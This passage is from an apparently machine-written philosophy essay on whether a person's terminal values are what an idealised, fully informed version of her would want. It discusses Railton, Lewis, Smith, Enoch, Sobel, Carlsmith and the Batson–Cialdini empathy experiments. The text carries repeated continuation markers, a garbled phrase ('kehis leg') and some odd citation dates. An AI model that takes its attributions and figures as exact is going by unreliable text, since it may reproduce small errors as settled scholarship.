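Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete information about himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no tendency to choose bad means to his ends. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie would find clear liquids distasteful, but he also knows what will happen if Lonnie stays dehydrated, so he might well choose them over milk.

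Asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself would be simpler, but it can give the wrong answer. For example, a retired teacher might love learning about ancient Rome for its own sake. A fully informed version of her would already know everything about Rome, so she would have no desire to learn more. If the teacher's values were whatever her informed self wanted for herself, learning about Rome would not be one of them. But her informed self has lost this desire only because she has finished learning. If we ask what she would want in the teacher's place, with books about Rome still unread, she can recommend reading them.

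Asking for advice doesn't completely solve the problem. Railton admits that the informed self may be unable to set aside her own desires when she advises the actual self. Someone who has long known everything about Rome might find it hard to see why anyone would enjoy reading about it. Railton compares this to a measurement that disturbs what it measures. He thinks it is a reason to be cautious about what we say is good for people, but not to give up on the idea.

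Railton rejects the "and because" part of the formula. He thinks facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him and also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. He compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person would give the correct probability that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate, but that probability depends on physics, not on her opinion.

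The difference from idealising subjectivism may be smaller than it looks. There are countless facts about Lonnie, and the relevant ones seem to be relevant because they would lead Lonnie-Plus to choose clear liquids. The facts that make something good for a person in itself are also harder to identify. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers a man who feels nothing for music but would love it if fully informed, and doubts that this gives him any reason to go to a music festival now.

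Railton also describes how real people could come to want what their informed selves would recommend. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he happens to see a sign for 7-Up, buys several bottles and feels much better the next morning. After a few similar trips, he may come to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, even if he never finds out why they help.

If people often learn in this way, they should usually be better judges of their own interests than outsiders are. They should also agree most about what is desirable in areas where they are alike and can learn by trial and error. Railton does not claim to know that these predictions are correct. The process works only when a person notices the effects of her actions, so it is much better suited to thirst than to concern for people she will never meet.

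Like Sidgwick, Railton is trying to explain what is good *for* a person. To explain her terminal values, we would have to ask what her informed self would want her to want for its own sake, whether or not it benefited her.

### Wanting to want something

In the 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something that "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance with it.

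Lewis changes the person less than Railton does, because the person only has to imagine the thing in question as fully as possible, not know everything. To find out whether she values solitude, someone would imagine weeks alone in great detail, including the boredom and the silence, and see whether she wants to want it.

On this definition, the violinist doesn't value her rival's breakdown, because she desires it but doesn't desire to desire it. On Brandt's test, her desire could count as rational if it was persistent enough. But a desire about one's own desires can be merely a means, like the wish not to act on an urge to yell at a drunk who might break a window. The definition therefore works for terminal values only if the person wants to have the desire for its own sake.

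Lewis defines values in terms of what "we" would value. According to Nolan, who "we" are may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the limiting case "we" may refer only to the speaker. That case is the relevant one for a particular person's terminal values.

It also makes one of Lewis's worries less serious. Lewis says his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had had different dispositions. That implication is uncomfortable for kindness in general, but it is hardly surprising that a particular person would have had different values if she had been a different sort of person.

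### Would fully rational people agree?

The 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Michael Smith, Lewis and Johnston, discusses theories of this kind. Smith makes the strongest claim about agreement. He contrasts love of a city with concern for justice. The people of Leningrad loved their city because they had grown up there, and had no reason to think Berliners were mistaken to love Berlin. But suppose one person cares about justice and another cares only about himself. Smith thinks that if their upbringings explain this difference and neither can justify his attitude, it no longer makes sense for one to disapprove of the other.

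Smith concludes that people think of moral concern as something that reason requires of everyone. On his theory, an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One possible principle is that relieving someone's pain when you can is to that extent desirable. If this principle is valid, every rational creature who reasoned from it would want to relieve the pain. Smith (2009) gives a similar account of desirability in general. When a person judges something desirable, she believes she would want it if she were "fully rational", meaning that she could not be criticised on rational grounds.

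None of this shows that fully rational people would agree. Smith is describing what people mean when they call something right, and he accepts that there may be no valid principles of the kind he needs. If there are none, every judgement that an act is right would, strictly speaking, be false, unless people changed what they meant by "right". Lewis replied that it doesn't help to relabel a disposition to value the right things as "rationality". Railton's theory doesn't need everyone to agree. He expects people to have similar interests only to the extent that they and their circumstances are similar.

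Smith's theory is hard to use as an account of what a particular person values. It implies that a man who cares only about himself would want to relieve other people's pain if he were fully rational. That may be a good reason to say that he *should* care about them, but it is odd to say that relieving their pain is already one of his terminal values.

The theory may also fail to satisfy the "and because" clause. The fully rational person wants to relieve pain because she reasons from a principle that relieving pain is desirable. Its desirability therefore seems to come before her wanting it, unless the principle is valid because rational people would want what it recommends.

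In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended idealisation to humanity as a whole. His *coherent extrapolated volition* is, roughly, what people would together want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI, which would act on the wishes these idealised people shared.

### How idealising differs from seeking equilibrium

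In reflective equilibrium, new facts matter only for how they affect the judgements a person already holds. Idealising a person instead means changing what she knows and can do, then working out what she would want. Most versions of idealisation don't require her wants to follow from any principles.

The two approaches can give different answers about the same person. Suppose a man judges that opera is worth caring about for its own sake, and this fits with everything else he thinks about art, but opera has never moved him. In reflective equilibrium, he could still hold that judgement, so opera could be one of his terminal values. On Brandt's account it isn't, unless knowing more about opera would make him want it. On Lewis's account it might be, because the man may wish he wanted it.

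Idealising may also help with the woman whose parents taught her that her brothers' interests matter more than her own, and who might still defer to her brothers in reflective equilibrium. Her idealised self could vividly imagine a life in which she counted as much as they did, and might want it. But she learned to defer to them as a child, and on Brandt's account a desire learned that early might survive no matter how many facts she considered.

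Smith's version is closest to reflective equilibrium because his fully rational person reasons from principles. Defenders of every version have to explain why its conditions for idealising a person are the right ones, and critics doubt they can do this without relying on further values.

### The doctor's idealised self

A doctor who smokes already knows the medical facts about smoking, so more information may make little difference. Brandt would have her picture her breathless patients every time she wanted a cigarette. By his definition, her craving would be irrational if it then faded and rational if it persisted, however much she regretted it.

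Railton's informed adviser would know how unpleasant it is to give up smoking, but would probably still want the doctor to want to stop. The adviser might also want her to have a less harmful way to get some relief after a bad shift.

Lewis's account seems to give the clearest answer, because the doctor wishes she didn't want to smoke. But she may wish this only because smoking is dangerous, and she might be happy to want cigarettes if they were harmless. In that case, her wish doesn't show that she places no value on the pleasure of smoking.

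On most versions of this view, medicine would probably remain one of the doctor's values. Her fully informed self might see that she would have enjoyed botany even more, and might wish she had chosen it at eighteen. But an adviser has to consider the doctor as she is now, with years of training and a love of the work.

The strangers' welfare may count for more on this account than in reflective equilibrium. The doctor will never meet the people she helps, but her idealised self could picture them as clearly as a patient in her own surgery. It also matters less whether we start with the doctor before or after she read the argument for giving, since a fully informed person would know it either way. She might still decide that she cares more about her own family, which Brandt's and Railton's conditions allow.

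On Smith's account, if the principle about relieving pain is valid, a fully rational version of the doctor would want to help the strangers, even if the doctor had never read the argument. So would a fully rational version of a colleague who gives nothing and has never wanted to. It is much easier to believe that the colleague ought to care about the strangers than that he already values their welfare.

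## Who or what decides which conditions are ideal

Anyone who defines a person's values by what she would want in ideal conditions has to choose those conditions. Railton's adviser knows everything, Lewis asks only for a full imagination, and Brandt forbids artificial relaxation, although it might help a frightened person think. If a terrified patient refuses an operation that he would accept when calm, he may have different values on a theory that requires calm than on one that doesn't.

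### Enoch and the watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what entitles subjectivists to impose any conditions at all. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to replace the flat battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a flat battery will make the watch wrong. If the time were whatever her watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and she would have no such reason to replace the battery.

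Enoch thinks idealising subjectivists are in this second position. On their view, nothing is valuable for a person independently of what she would want, so there is nothing for her wants to match. It is then unclear why it should matter if she is ignorant or frightened. If they answer that ignorance and fear make people want the wrong things, they seem to assume that some things are wrong to want regardless of anyone's attitudes.

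Defenders of idealisation could answer that it gives more believable results, but Enoch considers this ad hoc, since many theories could be adjusted to give the same results. They could also point out, as Lewis did, that people already trust their desires more after fully imagining what they want. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent facts about value that imagination helps them to see.

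Enoch makes one exception, for subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. The exception is large because, as Sobel notes, Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories as such revisions.

The challenge also applies only to the constitutive reading, since on the evidential reading there are already values to track.

### What an option is really like

Sobel replies that idealising does track a fact, but the fact is about what the option is like, not about its value. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. They could do all this with no idea which flavour should win. The precautions let her find out what each flavour is really like, and her own liking then determines the winner.

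A woman who longs to marry her incompatible sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel thinks an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. That gives subjectivists a reason to favour informed desires without assuming which objects are valuable.

Enoch also argued that subjectivists, who want a person's good to suit her as she is and not seem alien to her, should favour her actual wants. Sobel answered that nobody feels alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because she doesn't yet know she would like it. Visitors to a town ask locals about restaurants without feeling that the advice threatens who they are. A person may, however, feel alienated from wants she already has, such as a craving she hates. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

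The ice cream test gives a good reason to require full information, but it is much less clear that it justifies the other usual conditions. The terrified patient may know exactly what the operation and its alternative would be like, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the answer he would give if he were calmer. Even the ice cream test requires a choice that accuracy alone can't settle. If someone prefers a rich flavour when she is hungry and a sorbet when she is full, the testers can keep her hunger constant, but facts about ice cream don't determine which level they should choose.

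Vividness raises a similar problem. The man about to buy a kitchen would give the money away if he clearly pictured the people whose sight it could restore. But if he then pictured his family round the table in the new kitchen just as clearly, he might want the kitchen again. To know which response counts, we need to know how much attention each picture deserves, and that looks like a judgement about what matters.

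Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. Most subjectivists use it to connect a person's good to what she *would* value in better conditions. In Dorsey's theory, idealisation helps to identify what the person actually values, and her good depends on that. Dorsey thinks that to value something, in the sense relevant to a person's own good, is to believe that it is good for her. Desire is a poor guide to what someone values, because an addict can desire what she doesn't value, and someone with burnout can value work she has stopped desiring.

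This is a promising answer to Enoch, since it gives the idealisation a fact about the person to get right. But it doesn't explain what makes something a terminal value unless we also accept the claim about belief, which has its own problems. A woman in a repressive community might sincerely believe that obedience is good for her without valuing it. She might also value things she doesn't think are good for her, such as the welfare of strangers.

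### Lives that exclude each other

Sobel's defence depends on the idealised person accurately understanding her options. But in 1994, Sobel had argued that nobody could understand every life open to her that well, and Connie Rosati made a similar case in 1995. Written descriptions would not be enough, because some things about a life can only be known by living it. So the idealised person would have to experience the lives herself, and some of those experiences can't be combined in one person.

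Suppose someone has to compare ten possible first kisses. If she experiences them one after another and remembers each, only one of the ten is a first kiss. By the tenth, she has already had nine kisses and is comparing it with those. The same problem affects whole lives. Someone who remembers decades in a big city can't find out what it is like to grow old in a remote village having known nothing else.

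She could instead forget each life before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. Each kiss would then be a real first kiss when it happened. But she would still make the comparison while remembering all ten, and each might then seem naive or trivial. It is also hard to say how a person would react to suddenly remembering hundreds of incompatible lives, or why her reaction should have any authority over someone who has lived only one.

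Rosati's version concerns the character of the person comparing lives. How a life feels depends partly on the traits of the person living it, so a contemplative life may be absorbing for a patient person and unbearable for a restless one. If the idealised person has a fixed character, she will misjudge the lives that need a different one. If her character changes with each life, we have to decide which character she should have when she makes the final choice.

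One reply is to compare only two lives at a time, so the person never has to hold hundreds in mind. This helps with the overload, but not with experiences that spoil each other, since the person can experience only one of two first kisses as a first. The results might also form a circle, like the preferences of the woman planning her holiday.

Lewis's less demanding approach is more promising. Someone can find out whether she values solitude for its own sake without ranking every life that contains it. The objection is therefore much less damaging to an account of terminal values than to an account of which life would be best for someone. It still matters when two of someone's values conflict, because she may have to compare things she can't fully appreciate together.

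### Going astray without a right answer

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had treated idealising subjectivism as a best guess about the nature of value, came to doubt that anyone could specify the ideal conditions. Carlsmith starts by imagining a robot whose programmers gave it the goal of making paperclips and stored that goal in one place. We could make the robot cleverer and better informed and check that its goal had stayed the same. But we would not need to idealise the robot to discover its values, because we could read them directly.

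Carlsmith assumes that people don't already have a consistent set of values in their heads. They have a tangle of desires, habits and convictions, which idealisation is supposed to turn into one. On the constitutive reading, a person's values are whatever this process produces, so we can't require it to leave her values unchanged. Yet some procedures are clearly unacceptable. If a blow to the head made someone want to eat bricks, nobody would think it had revealed that she valued this all along.

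Harder cases involve no physical damage. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Should her idealised self read it? She now considers it a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes.

One possible test is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could convince his audience of anything. This test would also count against the way people come to love whichever town and family they grow up with, though few would call that brainwashing. And it would not exclude the novel, which works because of its content.

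Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have if she were idealised.

### The same conditions for everyone

Full information is the best candidate for an ideal condition that applies to everyone. Someone who has it won't be mistaken about how to achieve her ends, and she can't be missing any fact she could learn about the world. If there are no independent facts about value, any remaining questions are hers to decide.

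However, no ordinary person could hold that much information. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of complex patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. The patterns compute something that Carlsmith can't understand, which is a little like happiness but probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create either this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

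If full information settles what Joe values, galaxy Joe is right about it. But galaxy Joe might equally be an alien who happens to have developed from Joe. Joe would agree with him after going through the same changes, but that doesn't show he is right, because the altruist would also agree with the novel after reading it. Few people deciding whether to put down a sick dog would defer to what the dog would want if it had a galaxy-sized brain, so we would need to explain why humans are different.

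A defender can reply that this is a reason to use less information. Joe doesn't need to know everything about the universe to discover whether he values puppies. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which facts are relevant and how far to enlarge his mind.

Full information may also leave a person's conflicts unresolved. If knowing some of the facts doesn't settle which of two ends she should prefer, it isn't obvious why knowing all of them would. Other conditions, such as calm, empathy or freedom from bias, might resolve the conflict. But a person may care more about an injustice when she is angry than when she is calm, and we can't call her anger a bias without saying what it distorts. A procedure that requires these conditions is no longer neutral about what to value.

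### Letting the person choose

Alternatively, the person's own attitudes could determine the procedure. If she trusts her judgement most when she is calm, being calm is one of her ideal conditions. This suits the spirit of subjectivism, since nobody else imposes standards on her.

It works less well if she is unsure whom to trust. She may admire both cool detachment and passionate commitment, and her preference on a given day may depend on the weather or the last book she read. She could use an idealisation to settle this, but she hasn't yet decided which one. Carlsmith compares her to a group that can't agree on a voting system and decides to vote on it using the best system.

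This approach also gives some of her attitudes priority over others. The violinist wants her rival to break down on stage, but wishes she didn't want it. If that wish is part of her picture of her ideal self, her desire for the breakdown no longer counts as one of her values. But both are desires, and we need a reason to let one exclude the other.

If a person's actual attitudes decide which conditions are ideal, her choice of procedure seems to be infallible. Suppose someone endorses a method of reflection and then learns that it would lead him to stop caring about his friends. He could reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. Other people endorse methods that would fix their present opinions for ever, including the false ones. One could reply that they wouldn't choose those methods if they thought about it more, but that appeals to their idealised attitudes rather than their actual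 ones.

### Procedures that approve of themselves

Appealing to a person's idealised attitudes to decide how to idealise her is circular, because we can't find out what those attitudes would be until we know how to idealise her.

We could require that whoever goes through a procedure would choose it again. Almost any procedure can pass this test. Suppose a cult trains a recruit until he cares only about obeying its leader. If someone asks him how people should decide what to value, he will recommend the training, because it produces obedient followers. Carlsmith concludes that this kind of approval is worth very little.

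Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because there is no obvious place to stop. Suppose a person's values are whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a thousand years of thought. A hundred copies might catch a mistake the ten missed, and another group might find fault with how the hundred organised their discussion. Real people stop thinking because they run out of time. That is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't explain why the answer they have reached by then should *define* what they value.

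### Creating values

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. A woman who already has full information might ask what she should do. The answer "whatever you would do with full information" doesn't help her, because she has the information and still hasn't decided. At some point she has to choose without trying to match what some other version of her would choose.

On this view, idealised selves are advisers. A person can consult a calmer self or a better informed one, and decide how much to defer to each. Someone who learned that his ideally informed self would be cruel could treat this as one more fact to respond to, and refuse to follow that self. Carlsmith thinks idealising subjectivism mostly reduces to two modest points unless we make strong assumptions about how people's minds work: people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and they can choose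 to treat the results of various kinds of reflection as authoritative.

A defender can answer that this asks for too much precision. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person must lose to be bald. Similarly, if almost every sensible way of idealising a woman's preferences would leave her with no interest in eating bricks, then she does not value eating them, even if some other questions about her values have no answer. This reply is stronger the more often different ways of idealising agree.

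Another answer is to idealise in small steps. A tired person can sleep, then read more, then talk to people who disagree with her, and at each stage the improved person decides what to do next. This is sensible advice, because the early steps are easy to recognise as improvements. It is less reliable as a definition of her values, since a cult could also convert a recruit gradually, with his approval at every stage.

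Carlsmith's own view has a similar difficulty. The terrified patient makes a choice when he refuses the operation. If any choice can create a value, his refusal may have made keeping his leg more important to him than staying alive. If only some choices can, such as calm or informed ones, someone still has to decide which conditions count. Carlsmith could say that the patient is free to revise his choice later, but the patient will die if he doesn't revise it soon.

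### Counting only what people already want

If nobody can say which conditions are ideal, an account of values might do without them. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, describes an earlier paper as arguing that subjectivists about welfare don't need to idealise. Lin doesn't accept subjectivism, partly because of what it implies about newborn babies. Chris Heathwood defended a similar position in 2005. On his version, a person always benefits to some extent from getting what she wants for its own sake, but getting it can be bad for her overall if it stops her from getting other things she wants.

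The main idea is to count only intrinsic wants, which are wants for things for their own sake. According to Sobel, Donald Hubin uses this idea to explain disappointment. If a person gets something and finds that she doesn't care for it, this is a sign that she never wanted it intrinsically, and we don't have to ask what an idealised version of her would have wanted.

Enoch objects that Hubin still has to explain why only intrinsic wants should count. That may be a fair question about welfare or reasons for action, but it is easy to answer for terminal values, which by definition exclude anything wanted only as a means.

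This approach deals fully with the widower's payments to the invented orphan, which are only a means. It also deals with the student who campaigns against an airport, if she does so only to impress her friend. Otherwise, stopping the airport is one of her terminal values.

It partly addresses the case of the terrified patient. He wants to live and he wants to kehis leg, so both are among his values whether or not he is calm. Heathwood could add that surviving would let the patient satisfy far more of his wants over the years. But that concerns what would be best for him, and it doesn't settle which of the two he values more while he is refusing.

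The remaining cases are harder. The man with the kitchen may already care a little about other people's sight, but counting his actual wants gives us no reason to weigh that concern as he would if he pictured the patients. If the woman planning her holiday prefers each destination for its own sake, her preferences are still circular. If the violinist wants her rival to fail for its own sake, that failure is one of her terminal values. If she also wants to be free of that desire for its own sake, being free of it is a terminal value too.

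For the doctor, this approach gives a long and rather unflattering list. It includes medicine and also the relief she gets from smoking, if she wants that relief for itself. It includes the strangers' welfare only if she has actually come to want it.

### Wants that deprivation has shaped

Adaptive preferences are wants that people have adjusted to what deprivation or oppression allows them. A girl who can't go to school may stop wanting an education. *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a 2018 book by Valerie Tiberius, discusses a contented slave who values a life of slavery. Many people find it hard to believe that such a life goes well for him, which looks like a reason to idealise his preferences. We could ask what he would want if he had formed his wants in freedom.

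Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, draws the opposite conclusion and argues that it is a mistake to use conditions such as autonomy to erase or replace the wants of people in this situation. Subjectivists can also explain, without idealising, why these people's well-being should not be limited to satisfying their adaptive wants.

Such an explanation might be that slavery frustrates the slave's other wants every day. He may have stopped wanting freedom, but he probably still wants to rest when he is exhausted, to avoid beatings and to keep his children near him. This explanation works less well the more completely he has adapted. The hardest case for a theory that doesn't idealise would be someone who had given up every want that slavery frustrates.

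Idealising has its own problem here, because almost everyone adapts to their circumstances. A man who loses his sight may give up painting and come to love the piano, and we don't usually think this love is less his own because he would still be painting if he could see. To discount the slave's wants but not the pianist's, we have to say which circumstances distort people's wants. The obvious difference is that slavery is unjust and blindness isn't, so we would be relying on a judgement about justice that neither man has to share.

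The woman whose parents taught her to put her brothers first is a similar case. Her deference may be misleading evidence about how well her life is going, but it is less clear that anything needs correcting when the question is what she values. She may really care more about her brothers' interests than her own, and her parents may have wronged her by bringing her up to do so.

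## Whether people want satisfaction or the things themselves

On the strong drive account, the doctor helps strangers as a means to an inner state, such as a warm feeling or relief from guilt. Love, knowledge and justice are means too. A man who loves his wife ultimately wants the feeling he has around her, and a historian who spends years in an archive ultimately wants to relieve her curiosity.

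The other accounts can count these things as terminal values. (Ruthenis's version of the planner account is a partial exception, because it gives the planner the single aim of satisfying its shards. But this satisfaction is a fit between a plan and a person's learned dispositions, not a feeling.)

Philosophers usually discuss this issue as a question about psychological egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* defines egoism as the view that all ultimate desires (desires for things for their own sake) are self-interested. Egoism is broader than the strong drive account, since an egoist could ultimately want to be rich. But the strong drive account, on which people ultimately want only their own inner states, is a form of egoism, so evidence against egoism is also evidence against it.

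### Butler's stone

In one of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued against egoists that desire comes before pleasure. People enjoy eating food more than they would enjoy swallowing a stone, and Butler thought this was because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. If the pleasure of getting something depends on already wanting it, people must want the food itself before they can get pleasure from eating it.

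The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the argument in his 1958 essay "Psychological Egoism". He retold a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was travelling by coach when he saw some piglets drowning in a slough. Lincoln stopped the coach and pulled them out. He told his companion that he had acted selfishly, since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg answered that the piglets could disturb Lincoln's peace of mind only because he cared about them.

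Feinberg also imagined a man called Jones, who has no interest in nature, art, sport, politics or other people, and wants only to be happy. It is hard to see how Jones could ever become happy, because there is nothing he would enjoy getting.

His third argument is that if "satisfaction" means getting what one wants, then saying people want only satisfaction never specifies what they want. They would want only to get what they want, which would be to get what they want, and so on.

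These arguments are weaker than they look, because a want can come before a pleasure and still be a means to it, as Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson pointed out in *Unto Others* (1998). Someone might play cards purely for the thrill of winning. She has to want to win, or winning would not thrill her, but she wants to win for the sake of the thrill. Butler showed that people desire food, but he did not rule out that they desire it only as a means to pleasure.

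Some pleasures don't seem to need a prior want. A person can enjoy the smell of lilac as she turns a corner without having wanted to smell anything. Feinberg's regress is also not a problem for a drive theorist who uses "satisfaction" to mean a feeling or the reduction of a bodily need, because the desire for satisfaction then has a definite object.

Jones might decide to cultivate an interest in astronomy because astronomers seem happy. If he succeeds, he may come to care about the stars for their own sake, as Schmidtz's surgeon may have come to care about surgery. His story suggests that a person who ultimately wanted only happiness would have a reason to acquire other terminal values, but it doesn't show that everyone who is happy has them.

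In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) distinguishes between getting pleasure from something and taking pleasure *in* it. If solar flares gave a man pleasure through some odd causal chain, he would not be taking pleasure in solar flares. In another example, a violinist delights in the idea of being the centre of attention at a party, but is too absorbed in playing to notice whether anyone is listening. Pallies thinks it is better for her if the guests are listening, even though she feels the same either way. This is a theory of well-being, so it isn't directly about what she terminally values. But it shows that a theory can give pleasure a central place without implying that only pleasure matters.

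Lincoln's case remains open. The piglets' squealing may have distressed him only as a foul smell would, so that he wanted to end his distress but had no concern for the piglets. To find out whether he cared about them, we would have to know whether he would have been equally content to drive on and forget them.

### Motives that outlive their origins

The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adults' motives often become independent of the needs that first produced them, which in 1937 he called "functional autonomy". He compared such a motive to a grown tree, which came from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it. His examples included a man who first went to sea to earn a living and now, as a wealthy banker, longs for the sea, and a craftsman who can't bring himself to do shoddy work although his income no longer depends on doing it well. Life goals as Gloor describes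 them would be another example, since they can outlast the needs that led people to adopt them.

But persistence alone doesn't make something a terminal value. Allport also cited an experiment in which rats kept scratching their ears long after the irritant had gone. That looks like a habit, and few people would say the rats had come to value scratching. Allport later separated such habits and addictions from the interests and values that are central to a person's sense of who she is.

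Another worry is that the motive may now serve a different need. The banker may miss his shipmates or his youth, and the craftsman may enjoy his reputation. Some writers go further and suspect that most apparent terminal values are instrumental. Wealth, prestige, safety and health help with almost any aim, so a person with very few ends would still pursue all of them. *The Elephant in the Brain* (Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, 2018) argues that people also hide selfish motives behind noble ones, often from themselves. For example, donors give more when others are watching and seldom check how much good their money does.

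That is good evidence that donors have mixed motives, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to the recipients. We also risk confusing what a desire does for a person's genes with what she wants. Sexual desire exists because it led to reproduction, yet people who use contraception plainly want sex without reproducing.

We can test whether someone wants a thing only for what it leads to by putting them in a situation where it no longer leads there. If the craftsman values good joints only for his reputation, he should lose interest in them when he works anonymously for a buyer who can't tell good work from bad, provided he knows the joints won't affect his reputation and has had enough time for any habit to fade. Alternatively, we could offer him an easier way to get the same reputation, which he should take if the joints are only a means to it.

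Greenberg describes a person who would fail this test. She goes into finance because she associates a lack of money with a lack of autonomy, works extremely hard for 30 years and then realises she has given her autonomy away. Her disappointment suggests she valued the career as a means to autonomy. If she had come to love finance for its own sake, she might have regretted her lost freedom but still wanted to stay.

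Neither version of the test is conclusive, because the experimenter may have forgotten to remove some other end. The test is especially hard to apply to love or justice, where the supposed further end is a feeling that normally comes with the thing itself. To separate the two, psychologists have offered people an easy way to get rid of the feeling without helping anyone, and philosophers have imagined a machine that supplies the feeling without the thing.

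### The woman receiving shocks

Watching people make sacrifices can't show whether they want satisfaction or the things themselves. As Batson and Shaw (1991) note, someone who gives up a place in a rescue craft may be trying to escape the guilt of letting others die. Daniel Batson, an American social psychologist, therefore designed experiments in which people could escape their discomfort without helping.

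In a 1981 experiment, Batson and his colleagues asked 44 women to watch another student, Elaine, attempt a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was really an actor on a videotape. After two trials she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

Half the observers knew that they could leave if they refused to help, while the others would have to watch eight more trials. The experimenters also varied how much empathy the observers felt, by showing them a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different. If people help only to end their own discomfort, they should leave when leaving is easy, however much empathy they feel. But if empathy makes them want Elaine's suffering to stop, leaving won't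 achieve that, because she will go on receiving shocks.

These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Observers who felt little empathy mostly left when they could, while almost all of those who felt a lot agreed to help. Each group had only 11 people, so one person's choice could move a percentage by nine points, but In-Mind's *Altruism* reports consistent results from more than half a dozen experiments with this design. In one variation, the experimenters said the shocks would be clearly painful, and then even high-empathy observers tended to leave when they could. This is compatible with altruism, since a person can want Elaine to be spared but want even more to avoid severe pain.

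An egoist could reply that leaving the room doesn't end the observer's distress. Most people who walked away from their mother when she was in trouble would expect to keep thinking about her. Observers who felt strongly for Elaine may have expected the same, and helped her so that they wouldn't keep thinking about her. In 2009, Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the person in need. Those with high empathy still helped even when they expected to stop easily.

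Batson's group also tested whether people help because they fear disapproval. Participants read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. Others answered in a sealed envelope and believed Janet would never learn that anyone had been asked. In both conditions, participants told to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than the rest did.

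### Cialdini's rival explanations

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad, and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. They gave some participants a placebo and said it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Among those who believed this, high empathy no longer led to more helping. Batson's group responded in 1989 with a test in which people expected something else to improve their mood soon, whether or not they helped. Those who felt strong empathy were still willing to help.

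In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues offered a more radical explanation than Cialdini's earlier one. They suggested that when people feel close to someone, they see part of themselves in that person, so helping that person would be partly a way of helping themselves.

In the first of their three studies, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They said how much they would help, from doing nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their empathic concern and their sense of "oneness" with the person. For oneness, they chose from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and rated the extent to which they would use the word "we" to describe the relationship.

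Both ratings predicted helping, but empathy made no significant difference when the researchers considered the two together. Oneness alone explained 30% of the variation in how much people said they would help, and empathy alone less than half of one per cent. The pattern was the same in a second study, which asked 74 students about taking care of a dead person's children, and in a third with 263 students, where the need ranged from finding a telephone to giving orphans a home.

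Cialdini and colleagues also criticised Batson's group, fairly, for ruling out selfish motives one at a time, in different situations. If guilt doesn't explain helping in one situation and sadness doesn't explain it in another, sadness could still explain the first and guilt the second.

Their conclusion doesn't follow from their data, though. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is being self-interested because the old woman will be *her*. Someone who chooses two overlapping circles doesn't thereby believe that she is literally her sister, and the researchers say they don't mean that people confuse their bodies or situations. "Oneness" may then be little more than closeness, and a person who feels close to her sister and offers her a room may still want her sister to be housed for her sister's sake.

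The researchers also appeal to evolution. Relatives share genes, so a gene can spread by making people help their relatives, and in this sense self-interest can include a relative's interests. This may well explain why people love their families, but it doesn't make that love a means to something else they want, since hardly anyone helps a relative in order to spread their own genes.

Batson's group repeated the comparison in two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as flaws in Cialdini's methods, and found that empathy did have an effect.

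### Where the dispute stands

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for all the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious. It points out, for example, that participants who believe God punishes selfishness could be helping out of fear, because a sealed envelope hides a selfish decision from the experimenter but not from God.

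People might also help because they want to follow a moral principle or a social norm, and nobody has properly tested this explanation against altruism. That is a serious gap in the case for altruism, but it doesn't support the strong drive account. Someone who helps Elaine because they ultimately want to do their duty wants something other than their own satisfaction.

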